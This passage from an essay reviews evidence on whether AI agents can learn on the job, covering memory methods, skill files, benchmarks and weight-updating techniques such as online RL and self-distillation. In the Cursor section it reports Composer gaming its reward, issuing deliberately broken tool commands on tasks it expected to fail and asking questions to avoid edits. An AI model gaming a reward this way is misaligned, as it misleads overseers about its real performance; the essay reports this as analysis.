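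A permanent newcomer might also be worth having if it is cheap. However, someone with experience may have to check its work. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge each submitted fix. Suppose a maintainer could solve a problem herself in 5 minutes, and an agent solves it with probability p. Checking the agent's attempt and redoing the failures takes her, on average,

3.5 + (1 − p) × 5 minutes.

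This is less than 5 minutes only if p is above 0.7. For a 20-minute problem, p has to exceed only 0.175. Maintainers judged fixes to easy problems faster than average, so the threshold for short problems is probably below 0.7. Still, an agent that never learns can save time on long problems even if it usually fails, but it has to be fairly reliable to save time on short ones. Short problems are also where a maintainer's knowledge of the code helps her most.

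### Whether agents accumulate experience

Patel accepts that models can learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs. After he rewrote them and told the model what he had changed, its suggestions became good. But it lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. Session summaries helped less than he had hoped. Claude Code often reversed an improvement he had worked out with it earlier, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

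He compares this to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play from the notes alone. No amount of notes would teach someone to play. But playing an instrument depends on the body in a way that most office work doesn't. One line of text can teach an agent which folder to use, and text can convey most of the facts and some of the procedure that Ana learned. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes can give a model the information it needs for a task, but that any general gain in intelligence has to wait for the next generation of models.

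The evidence from 2026 mainly concerns Patel's claim that models don't accumulate experience. Claude Opus 5's improvement in Learn2Play Bench shows that a strong model can now improve on its initial performance, as long as the harness keeps a record of earlier attempts. However, the model played only five or ten rounds of each game and received clear results. Patel's editors had to work out for themselves what would interest his audience, and the games don't test anything like that. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen still considers people better than AI at continual learning. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) also treats AI that learns from its deployment as still to come.

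Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, soon replied to the June essay. He agreed with much of it but thought that reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does. His best guess is that people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. Models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably, especially when training pushes them to find whatever gets a good verdict, and because they learn less from each correction. Greenblatt considers both to be differences of degree. He thought that simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's transcripts, but that no company offered this as an easy feature.

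Even a difference of degree can keep a model from learning on the job. If an editor learns from one remark and a model needs 500, a single employer will never make enough remarks to teach the model. When a reader asked Greenblatt for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample efficient, he conceded that there was no great public evidence of recent gains in the algorithms. He inferred the gains from the companies' strong incentive to find them.

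### Is learning what holds agents back?

Greenblatt's larger objection is that something else limits AI on most useful tasks. When he wrote, agents couldn't match a programmer who had three hours to work on a problem. He thought this was usually because the models got confused or were bad at acting as agents. If so, a perfect memory wouldn't have helped them much.

Another reader worried that the tests behind such claims favor agents without long-term memory. METR's paper supports this, because METR deliberately chose tasks that need little context. Agents usually fail those tasks for reasons other than missing experience, but that doesn't show what would limit them in a real job. Greenblatt's objection has probably also weakened since 2025. Agents have improved a great deal at self-contained problems, as their ARC-AGI-3 scores show, so a larger share of their failures should now come from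 missing context instead of confusion. METR's comparison with maintainers could test this, but the models it tested are now two years old.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that AI doesn't have to resemble a human worker. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he compares AI companies to engineers developing the Wright brothers' airplane into a 737, not trying to build a bird. He expects language models to learn continually, but not in the way people do. He says they already pick up context very quickly, and that ChatGPT's memory feature has become far better for him. He thinks larger systems will eventually produce something indistinguishable from human learning. He also suggests that companies may want AI to assist workers rather than replace them.

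Patel's argument doesn't require AI to learn the way people do, so the airplane comparison doesn't refute it. He could accept any method that makes a model better at his transcripts after six months. Lambert's evidence that larger models will achieve this is mainly his own experience with one feature. And if AI only assists workers, Patel's conclusion that it can't replace them still holds.

Lambert also repeats Chollet's question to Patel about how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. Within a session the two may be the same, so Patel's case depends on whether agents retain what they learn after the session ends.

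### Training skills before the job

AI companies can get around some of these problems by training models on common tasks, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet, before releasing them. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that such training is either pointless, because models will soon learn at work by themselves, or a sign that human-level AI isn't close. He observes that people don't have to practice using every program they might need in advance.

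The claim that such training would be pointless is too strong. Suppose that a model can learn a spreadsheet program on the job at a cost of c, and that N customers would each have to pay that cost. A company can instead train the skill into the model once, at a cost of C. Advance training is cheaper whenever

C < N × c.

With a million customers, advance training can be worthwhile even when C is nearly a million times c, so it can make sense even for a model that learns very well on the job. Schools teach bookkeeping for much the same reason. Patel anticipates this objection and agrees that advance training makes sense for browsers and other common tools. But he thinks people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company. For those skills, N is close to 1, so the saving disappears.

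Patel's example is a biologist he met at a dinner, whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that a lab would need a separate training project for its own way of preparing slides and for each other small task, and that these projects would cost more than they saved. A human assistant can learn from an explanation and some experience, then apply the lesson to other slides.

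The strength of this example depends on how much work a training project takes. Greenblatt thinks an AI could run the training itself, at least for tasks like Patel's transcripts. A software company could also adapt a general model to legal work, and a law firm could adapt that version to its own cases. If a project needed only an afternoon of computing and no engineer, a lab might well run one just to identify macrophages. Training for the Q programming language in 2025 took much more work, because hundreds of problems had to be prepared and checked.

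The other half of the dilemma relies on company spending as a sign of how far away human-level AI is. Some people who expect rapid progress say companies need the current training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the problem of learning. Patel answers that such a researcher wouldn't need to practice making consultants' slides, so the companies must expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job. But a company could also pay for that practice because it wants to sell a useful product this year. The spending is good evidence that current models don't pick up these skills well enough by themselves, and Patel's 2026 account of a multibillion-dollar market in expert training data suggests this hasn't changed. The spending is much weaker evidence about how long the problem will last.

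Patel also finds it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. Greenblatt disagrees, and thinks AI will probably fully automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people. Some parts of that research suit current models well, because a change to a training program may produce a measurable result within hours. Choosing which question to study is more like the work of Patel's editors, because a researcher may not know for years whether she chose well.

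## Learning kept in context, notes and memory

An agent whose weights never change can still improve if its harness saves something from its work and puts it back into the context window later. *CLIN* (2023) describes an early example, an agent that kept a written memory while it repeated tasks such as growing a plant in a simulated world, and that improved over several attempts. Later methods differ in what they save, who writes it, how it gets back to the model, and how they fail.

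### A longer context

The simplest method is to keep everything in the context window. The harness keeps one session open, and the user's requests, the agent's commands, their output and any corrections accumulate there. Nobody has to decide what is worth saving, and the model can use any part of the record at every step.

The cost is memory. For each token in the window, the model keeps the intermediate numbers it will need later, known as the key-value cache. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer keeps two lists of 1,024 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number:

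80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes per token.

That is about 2.6 million bits. Dividing it by the 0.075 bits of weight space per training token gives the ratio of 35 million in Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay.

This ratio greatly overstates the difference in learning. The model computes the cache from the text, so the cache contains no information beyond what is in the text and the weights. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can specify any one of them. Dividing 17 by 0.075 gives a ratio of about 230.

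Even the smaller ratio doesn't measure knowledge. A model with a phone book in its context has stored a lot of information, but it can't work out a number that isn't in the book. The thousandth web page that names Paris as the capital of France gives the weights almost nothing new to store, so an average of 0.075 bits per token can still amount to a lot of knowledge.

But the cache takes up a lot of memory. For Llama 3 70B, a cache of a million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes its weights need. Engineers can shrink the cache, but it still grows with every hour of work.

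### Compaction

When the context window is nearly full, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary the model writes. The summary stays in the window, so the agent doesn't have to search for it.

The model has to write the summary before it knows what later work will require, which is how Claude Code lost the reasons behind Patel's improvements. His 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast puts the interval between summaries at about 30 minutes. A 40-hour week would then contain 80 of them. If a detail has a 99 percent chance of surviving each summary, its chance of surviving the week is

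0.99^80 ≈ 45 percent.

An agent can recover some lost details by rereading its files, but the files often don't record why someone made a choice.

Compaction is still hard to beat. *Context Language Models* (2026) tested a new way of managing context on two sets of coding tasks, using an open model with a window of only 32,000 tokens. The new method scored 73.7 percent on one set, compared with 67.0 percent for Codex-style summaries. On the other set it only matched the summaries, but it needed less computation.

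### Instruction files and skills

Developers usually write a project's instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, themselves, and the harness loads them automatically. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that several load a subfolder's instructions only when the agent opens a file there. With one of these agents, Ana's company could put a note in the billing folder about the customer who never switched versions, and the note would take up no space in the context during other work.

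In tests on real programming problems, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed these files and tested and explored more, but didn't perform significantly better. Tests of whether code works may miss part of the benefit, since a program can run correctly with a file in the wrong folder.

A skill file describes a procedure for a whole class of tasks, and it may come with scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent sees what skills are available and opens the ones that seem relevant. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured the effect on 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and office work. Averaged over 18 combinations of model and harness, skills from human experts raised the pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before it started the task:

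| Agent | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Skills from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Some never opened the files they had written, some had less effort left for the task after writing them, and some followed wrong advice that was stated confidently. But the agents wrote these skills before they had tried the task, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent can write down what it learned from doing a job. *FinSkillBench* (2026) had a similar result in investment work, where most of the agents loaded their own skills in 97.7 percent of attempts but rarely became more accurate.

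Agents can do better when a program keeps improving the skill. *Skill^∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill and optimizes it automatically. On SkillsBench, agents had a pass rate of 60.7 percent with the optimized skills, 56.4 percent with human-written skills and 45.5 percent with no skills. So a good skill doesn't always require a human expert, but a single draft written from general knowledge isn't enough.

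Another problem is finding the right skill in a large collection. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that pass rates dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load, and when the researchers added distracting skills from a collection of 34,000.

### Retrieval from stored episodes

A harness can also keep past work in a store outside the context window. After each task, it saves the full record or a lesson that the model has written. Before the next task, it searches the store for similar entries and adds only the closest few to the context, so the store can grow for years without filling the window. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes two established systems that save and retrieve past work this way.

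Retrieval fails if the search misses the relevant entry or returns one that only looks relevant. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on a series of code repairs by keeping the stored skills the same and changing only which tasks could retrieve them. That change determined whether a skill that helped with one kind of repair raised or lowered overall performance. Even a successful search may not be enough. In *StreamMemBench*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested eight memory systems for personal assistants and found that they often failed to use stored evidence.

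Stored lessons can also get worse as the model revises them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents could write, edit and delete their own memories during a long series of grid puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
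| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models lost at least ten points from their peaks. Zhang and colleagues say all four fell back to their no-memory level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its own.

In a second experiment, the rewriting itself lowered accuracy. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 of the puzzles without any memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. When it summarized all the solutions together, it still solved all 19. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6 percent by the tenth round. The model sometimes merged puzzles that needed different methods, or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

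Keeping the original records avoids much of this. In most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, raw records did about as well as lessons, much as they did in Learn2Play Bench. But a store of raw records keeps growing, and somebody eventually has to summarize it or select from it.

### Cartridges

A Cartridge is a compact memory that a training program makes for a fixed body of documents. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) describes the process:

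1. The program splits the documents into chunks, and the model quizzes itself on each chunk. This produces a large set of practice conversations.
2. The program creates a key-value cache of a fixed size, much smaller than the documents would normally need.
3. Using the practice conversations, it adjusts the numbers in this cache until the model answers as if it had the documents in front of it. The model's weights stay fixed.

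The harness later loads the finished cache ahead of a user's question. A Cartridge for Llama 3 70B with room for 2,000 tokens would take up about 650 megabytes, even if the documents ran to a million tokens and would otherwise need 330 gigabytes.

According to *Cartridges* (2025), which introduced the method, a model using a Cartridge answers varied questions about as well as one given the full documents, while ordinary ways of compressing a cache lose information. Cartridges also did better than adapters trained on the same material, and a harness can load several together even if they were trained separately.

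Each Cartridge takes computation to train before anyone can use it, and needs more training when the documents change, so the method suits a company manual better than a job that changes every day. Nobody can read a Cartridge to find and correct an error, as a developer can with notes. *Cartridges* suggests long-term memory for chatbots as a future use, but its experiments use documents rather than an agent's own experience.

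### The saxophone students

Patel argues that an agent can't build up new skills from written notes, using the example of saxophone students who each inherit only notes on earlier mistakes. The example is convincing partly because every student is a beginner, whereas an agent's next session starts with all the abilities of the previous one. A closer comparison would be a series of professional saxophonists who each play one night with the same band. A note that the singer always comes in two bars early would help the next player immediately, because she can already play. Expert skill files raised pass rates by an average of 16.6 points, so text can evidently convey a procedure to a reader with the necessary abilities.

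The students also get no recording of earlier attempts, while an agent can get the full record, including examples of good and bad results. Such a record helps with skills that are easier to demonstrate than to explain.

Like the saxophone, some workplace skills are hard to learn from written notes. The biologist who distinguishes macrophages from similar-looking dots probably couldn't write down a rule that would let a newcomer do it. A video editor who knows when to cut after a joke has the same difficulty, as does a salesperson who can tell from a client's voice when to stop pushing. Fifty labeled slides might be enough for a model that can already detect the relevant details, but notes won't help if it can't detect them. Most of what Ana learned about her codebase can be written down, like the note about the singer. Her sense of how much testing a change needs can only partly be written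 down, since past cases would help an agent but wouldn't cover every new one.

### Scores against an agent that keeps nothing

To measure what memory contributes, researchers run the same agent twice on a series of related tasks, once with memory and once with a reset before each task. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide the difference by the room for improvement:

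gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 15 ÷ 60, or 25 percent.

One of their six tasks involves 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. A column called "vrf" shows whether a purchase is verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, a migration changes table names and formats, so the agent also has to notice which memories are out of date.

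The best result was a gain of 25.4 percent, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. Several memory systems used the same model, GPT-5.4, which allows a fairer comparison:

| What GPT-5.4 used | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Codex, with compaction | 14.6% | $27.20 |
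| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model rewrites | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

A full history outperformed ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 did as well as the full history at the same cost. Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that a full history outperforms dedicated memory systems is therefore too broad. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a talk about the benchmark, describes a failure by an agent with a notepad. The agent's notes contained definitions that applied to the medical study it was working on, but it dismissed them as belonging to a different study.

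Each series in this benchmark contains only one kind of task, which makes a full history unusually helpful. Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Routed Continual Learning*, mixed 301 problems from all six tasks with 97 customer-service conversations at a simulated bank. They also tried using a language model to sort the problems into groups with separate histories. On their scale, 1 is the highest possible score:

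| Memory | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.178 | 0.060 | −0.055 |
| One history for everything | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.092 | −0.030 |
| Separate histories | 0.387 | 0.340 | 0.209 | 0.211 |
| Separate groups, each with its own type of memory | 0.464 | 0.401 | 0.243 | 0.213 |

A single mixed history helped very little, and Opus 5 did slightly worse with it than with no memory. Separate histories helped all four models a lot. The results in the last row may be a little too favorable, because Philip and colleagues chose the available types of memory while working with the benchmark's tasks, but most of the improvement came from separating the histories, which doesn't depend on that choice.

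Memory may make an agent faster without making its final work better. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of three to five related machine learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. They scored the final solution, and also averaged the best score so far over the 30 minutes. If two agents both finish with a score of 80, but one goes from 0 to 80 after 3 minutes and the other after 12, their averages are 72 and 48.

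| Agent | Change in the average | Change in the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The agents with memory led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs, so final differences of less than a point could easily be chance. A company with many short, urgent tasks would still benefit from the faster early progress.

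*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. Its 120 tasks cover 89 professional roles, and each task has five assignments that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks. These scores depend on both memory and general ability, so they don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from poor learning.

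### New lessons and old knowledge

An agent may improve by remembering something from pretraining rather than learning something new. If it recognizes a well-known public dataset after a few minutes, it can write down the name and use a published solution next time. Subtracting the score of an agent without memory doesn't remove this effect, because that agent may fail to recognize the dataset on some tasks.

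Benchmark designers therefore try to make old knowledge useless. Asawa and colleagues use made-up conventions, such as the odd price formats. Qin and colleagues replace the names of public datasets with neutral labels, though a model might still recognize a dataset from its numbers.

Qin and colleagues also tested agents on a series of energy forecasting problems. Each agent started fresh but received cards with lessons that agents had written earlier, either from the same series or from an unrelated one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards raised the final score about as much as the relevant ones. Some of the benefit must have come from general advice, which a capable model probably knew already but hadn't applied. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends also comparing the agent with one that has the full history and one that has a fixed reference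 library. The second comparison shows whether accumulating experience helps the agent more than just having useful documents.

Notes that remind an agent of something only work where pretraining covered the subject, so predicting how agents will do in unfamiliar jobs requires knowing whether their notes remind them of things or teach them something new. In SkillsBench, expert skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, and the researchers attribute such differences to how well pretraining covers each field. An agent may therefore be least able to supply for itself the knowledge it most needs from its job.

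### Six months in one window

Optimists hope that a context window large enough to hold six months of work will make it unnecessary to update a model's weights. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of work, or 1,040 hours, comes to about 2.8 million tokens of text, only about three times what a million-token window holds. An agent's record would be longer because it includes program output and the model's own reasoning. Patel puts an hour of video at about a million tokens, so the same six months on video would take about a billion.

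Getting the model to use so much material well is a larger difficulty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in an interview that quality can decline when a model is trained on short contexts and then run on longer ones. Training on six months of work would require many examples of work that long, with results to learn from. Patel infers that skills from short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. The results from mixed histories are more direct evidence, because strong models gained almost nothing from one long record of unrelated tasks, and most jobs involve such a mix.

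Patel also argues that people learn by compressing experience into general understanding, and that some people with near-perfect recall have trouble with abstractions. He cites no study for this, and a model can already use the general knowledge in its weights to interpret what it recalls. His practical objection is stronger. Even in his optimistic scenario for late 2027, a context holds about a week of work, so an agent would still need a way to retain lessons over the other 25 weeks.

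For jobs where experience consists mostly of facts, procedures and written cases, agents can probably learn without changing their weights. Separate histories and well-tested skill files already recover a good part of the benefit, and both can improve without a longer context window. The case is much weaker for skills like playing the saxophone, where notes and examples can't supply the ability the model lacks. No benchmark here settles the question for either kind of job, since the longest series has a few hundred short tasks and none follows an agent through six months of real work.

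## Learning that changes the weights after deployment

For skills that an agent can't learn from notes and examples, such as recognizing macrophages, a lab may have to change the agent's weights. The training methods that companies use before release also work afterward, but it is hard to get a useful change from the small amount of material that one job produces without damaging the model's existing abilities.

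### Why one person's work is hard to learn from

Each step of Olmo's pretraining used about 8 million tokens, while a developer's correction about a folder contains perhaps a dozen. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that material from one user is narrow as well as scarce, so repeated training on it is more likely to harm the model's general abilities.

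Rewards are scarce too. RLVR compares several attempts at the same task, but an agent at work usually gets only one. Ana's company can't send a customer eight versions of the same invoice to see which one he pays. With a single attempt in the group, its reward equals the group's average, so the advantage is always zero and the model learns nothing. Other forms of reinforcement learning can use single attempts, but they still need a reward, and often nobody gives one. A developer who closes a session without comment may be satisfied or may have given up.

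In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel calls a task "grindable" if agents can attempt it many times from the same starting point. Agents have improved more slowly at using websites and office software than at programming, although success is easy to check in both. He thinks an underrated reason is that website and office tasks are less grindable. A thousand agents can practice on identical copies of a codebase, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that practiced on its checkout page. Engineers can build copies of such websites but not of an election or a court case, so an agent would have to learn from a few real ones.

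Even with enough examples and a clear reward, training can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new material, because different tasks share weights. Suppose a tiny model estimates how many tests a code change needs by adding w1 if the change affects billing and w2 if it affects tax. It first learns from changes that affect both and need 10 tests, then from changes that affect only billing and need 9.

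| Stage | w1 | w2 | Estimate for billing and tax (correct: 10) | Estimate for billing only (correct: 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first task | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| After training on the second task alone | 9 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| After training on both together | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

None of the new examples involved tax, so training on them didn't change w2. It raised w1 until the new answer was right, which made the old answer wrong. The last row shows that the model could have handled both tasks, but training reaches those weights only if it includes some of the old examples, which engineers call replay. Replay works well, but it requires more training as the model learns more, because there are more old examples to repeat.

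Another remedy is to add a third weight that applies only to changes that affect billing but not tax. Setting it to 4 corrects the new answer and leaves the old one at 10.

### What Cursor learns from its users

Cursor gets around the shortage of data by pooling the responses of all its users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. The model gets 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

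0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only if p is above 25 percent, so training favors suggestions above that threshold. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere.

The update rule is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect fresh responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At the average rate, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time.

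The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the benefit was a drop in unwanted suggestions. If the old acceptance rate was 30 percent, for example, rejections would fall from 70 to 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made, while acceptances would stay at about 30. That is a real improvement for a tool that interrupts people while they type, but it is only one general lesson.

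A single user couldn't have taught the model even this much. Distinguishing a 31 percent acceptance rate from a 30 percent one with the usual statistical confidence takes about 33,000 suggestions from each version. A developer who saw 200 suggestions a day would need more than 300 working days to test both.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its programming agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that the machine-learning site Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, describes a training cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has become worse. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied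 follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent.

Composer also learned to increase its reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded attempts with an invalid tool command, so Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts didn't count against it. Later, it avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward had no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward. A company that trained an agent on its own few sessions might have the same problem and not notice, since a handful of broken commands would look like ordinary errors.

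Both products give every user the same weights. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations and wants to learn from longer tasks, where users respond less often but judge a finished result.

### Self-distillation, one update at a time

On-policy self-distillation might allow a model to learn from a single session without a reward. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the two are the same model, but only the teacher has the session's context in its input. "On-policy" means training uses text the student wrote.

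Call the task x, the session's context c and the student's attempt y. For each token in the attempt, the training program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to every possible next token:

loss = average over positions t of D(student given x and y up to t ‖ teacher given x, c and y up to t)

D(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q)

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Training holds the teacher's probabilities fixed and changes the student so that its probabilities move closer to them.

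In the folder example, an update could go as follows:

1. During a session, a developer tells the agent that code for outside requests belongs in the folder "api." This correction is c.
2. The student gets a new task, to write code that handles refund requests, without the correction. It starts to write a file path.
3. For the folder name, the student gives "utils" 70 percent, "api" 20 percent and everything else 10 percent. It picks "utils."
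4. The teacher processes the same attempt with the correction in its context. It gives "utils" 5 percent, "api" 90 percent and everything else 5 percent.
5. Treating "everything else" as one token, the loss here is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or about 1.6. At most other tokens the correction makes no difference, so the loss is close to zero.
6. The update makes "utils" less likely and "api" more likely, and has little effect on anything else.

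Patel prefers self-distillation to fine-tuning the model on the session's transcript, which would train it to repeat everything anyone said. Self-distillation also gives a training signal at every token, whereas RLVR gives one number for an entire attempt.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several forms of extra context, including demonstrations that the teacher gets in advance and feedback that arrives after the attempt, such as a reviewer's comments. The method in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) comes closest to Patel's proposal because it transfers knowledge from a model's context into its weights, but it requires practice tasks as well as the knowledge itself. For example, a model can learn in context from one sentence about a folder, but self-distillation also requires requests that lead the student to choose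 a folder.

### When the attempt starts with a mistake

The known weakness of this method appears after step 6. The student has put the file in "utils," and the rest of its attempt follows from that choice. With the correction in its context, the teacher may give a high probability to a word like "Wait," which would begin a change of direction. But the next token in the attempt is the one the student wrote, so the teacher never predicts what should come after "Wait" and instead gives "Wait" a high probability again at the following token.

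Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this prefix failure in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*. In their analysis, even an ideal teacher in this position gives only the first step of the recovery. The formula for D makes this worse because it weights each token by the student's probability. If the student assigns "Wait" a probability of 1 percent and the teacher assigns it 50 percent, that token contributes only 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5), or about −0.04, to the loss. Swapping the student and teacher in the formula raises the contribution to 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or almost 2, but this can push the student so hard toward unfamiliar text that training becomes unstable.

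Jiang and colleagues remedy this by having the teacher rewrite the attempt before training, so the student learns from a version in which each token follows from a corrected one. With this change, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model solved 9 of 23 competition math problems that it had failed in all 16 earlier attempts at each, nearly twice as many as with the best earlier method. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists other remedies, such as cutting attempts off at a fixed length or letting the teacher write some of the tokens.

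### Gains on new tasks and losses on old ones

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) report the most complete measurements of forgetting under self-distillation. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to answer chemistry questions, choose the right command for a software tool, and answer medical questions. Each training example included an expert answer, which only the teacher received. The "old" columns give the average score on six general tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction following.

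| Training | Science: new / old | Tools: new / old | Medicine: new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then a repair stage | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

The model learned more and forgot much less with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning. After the science training, the self-distilled model's score for following instructions still fell from 74.3 to 66.8, but gains in programming partly offset that drop in the average. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the same score to 35.3. When the team trained one model on all three tasks in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while with ordinary fine-tuning the model lost each skill as training on the next began.

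Learning also depended on what the teacher was given. In another test, the model learned from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89 percent of questions fully correctly when the teacher had both the article and a worked answer, but only 75 percent when the teacher had just the article. A session transcript rarely contains worked answers, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to learning on the job. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations to future work.

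The best teacher was a running average of the student's past weights, which moved only 1 to 5 percent of the way toward the current student after each update. A frozen teacher was stable but fell behind. When the current student was its own teacher, small random changes compounded until training broke down. The method depends on how well the model learns in context. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. It took about four times as long to run.

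Results in mathematics are much less encouraging. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on math and programming. Reasoning improved only under narrow conditions. Otherwise the models wrote longer answers without benefit, got steadily worse or stopped working properly. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) identifies the main failure in mathematical reasoning as collapse, a gradual narrowing of the ways a model can approach a problem.

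One reason may be that a teacher with the solution expresses no uncertainty. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty and make its reasoning worse, even when it learns from correct solutions. A student without the solution still needs to stop and check its work. This problem should matter less for a folder convention, because the student can learn the missing fact, whereas the solution to one math problem is of little use on the next. Judgment at work, such as knowing how much testing a change needs, could be more like the math problems.

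### A hundred scenarios

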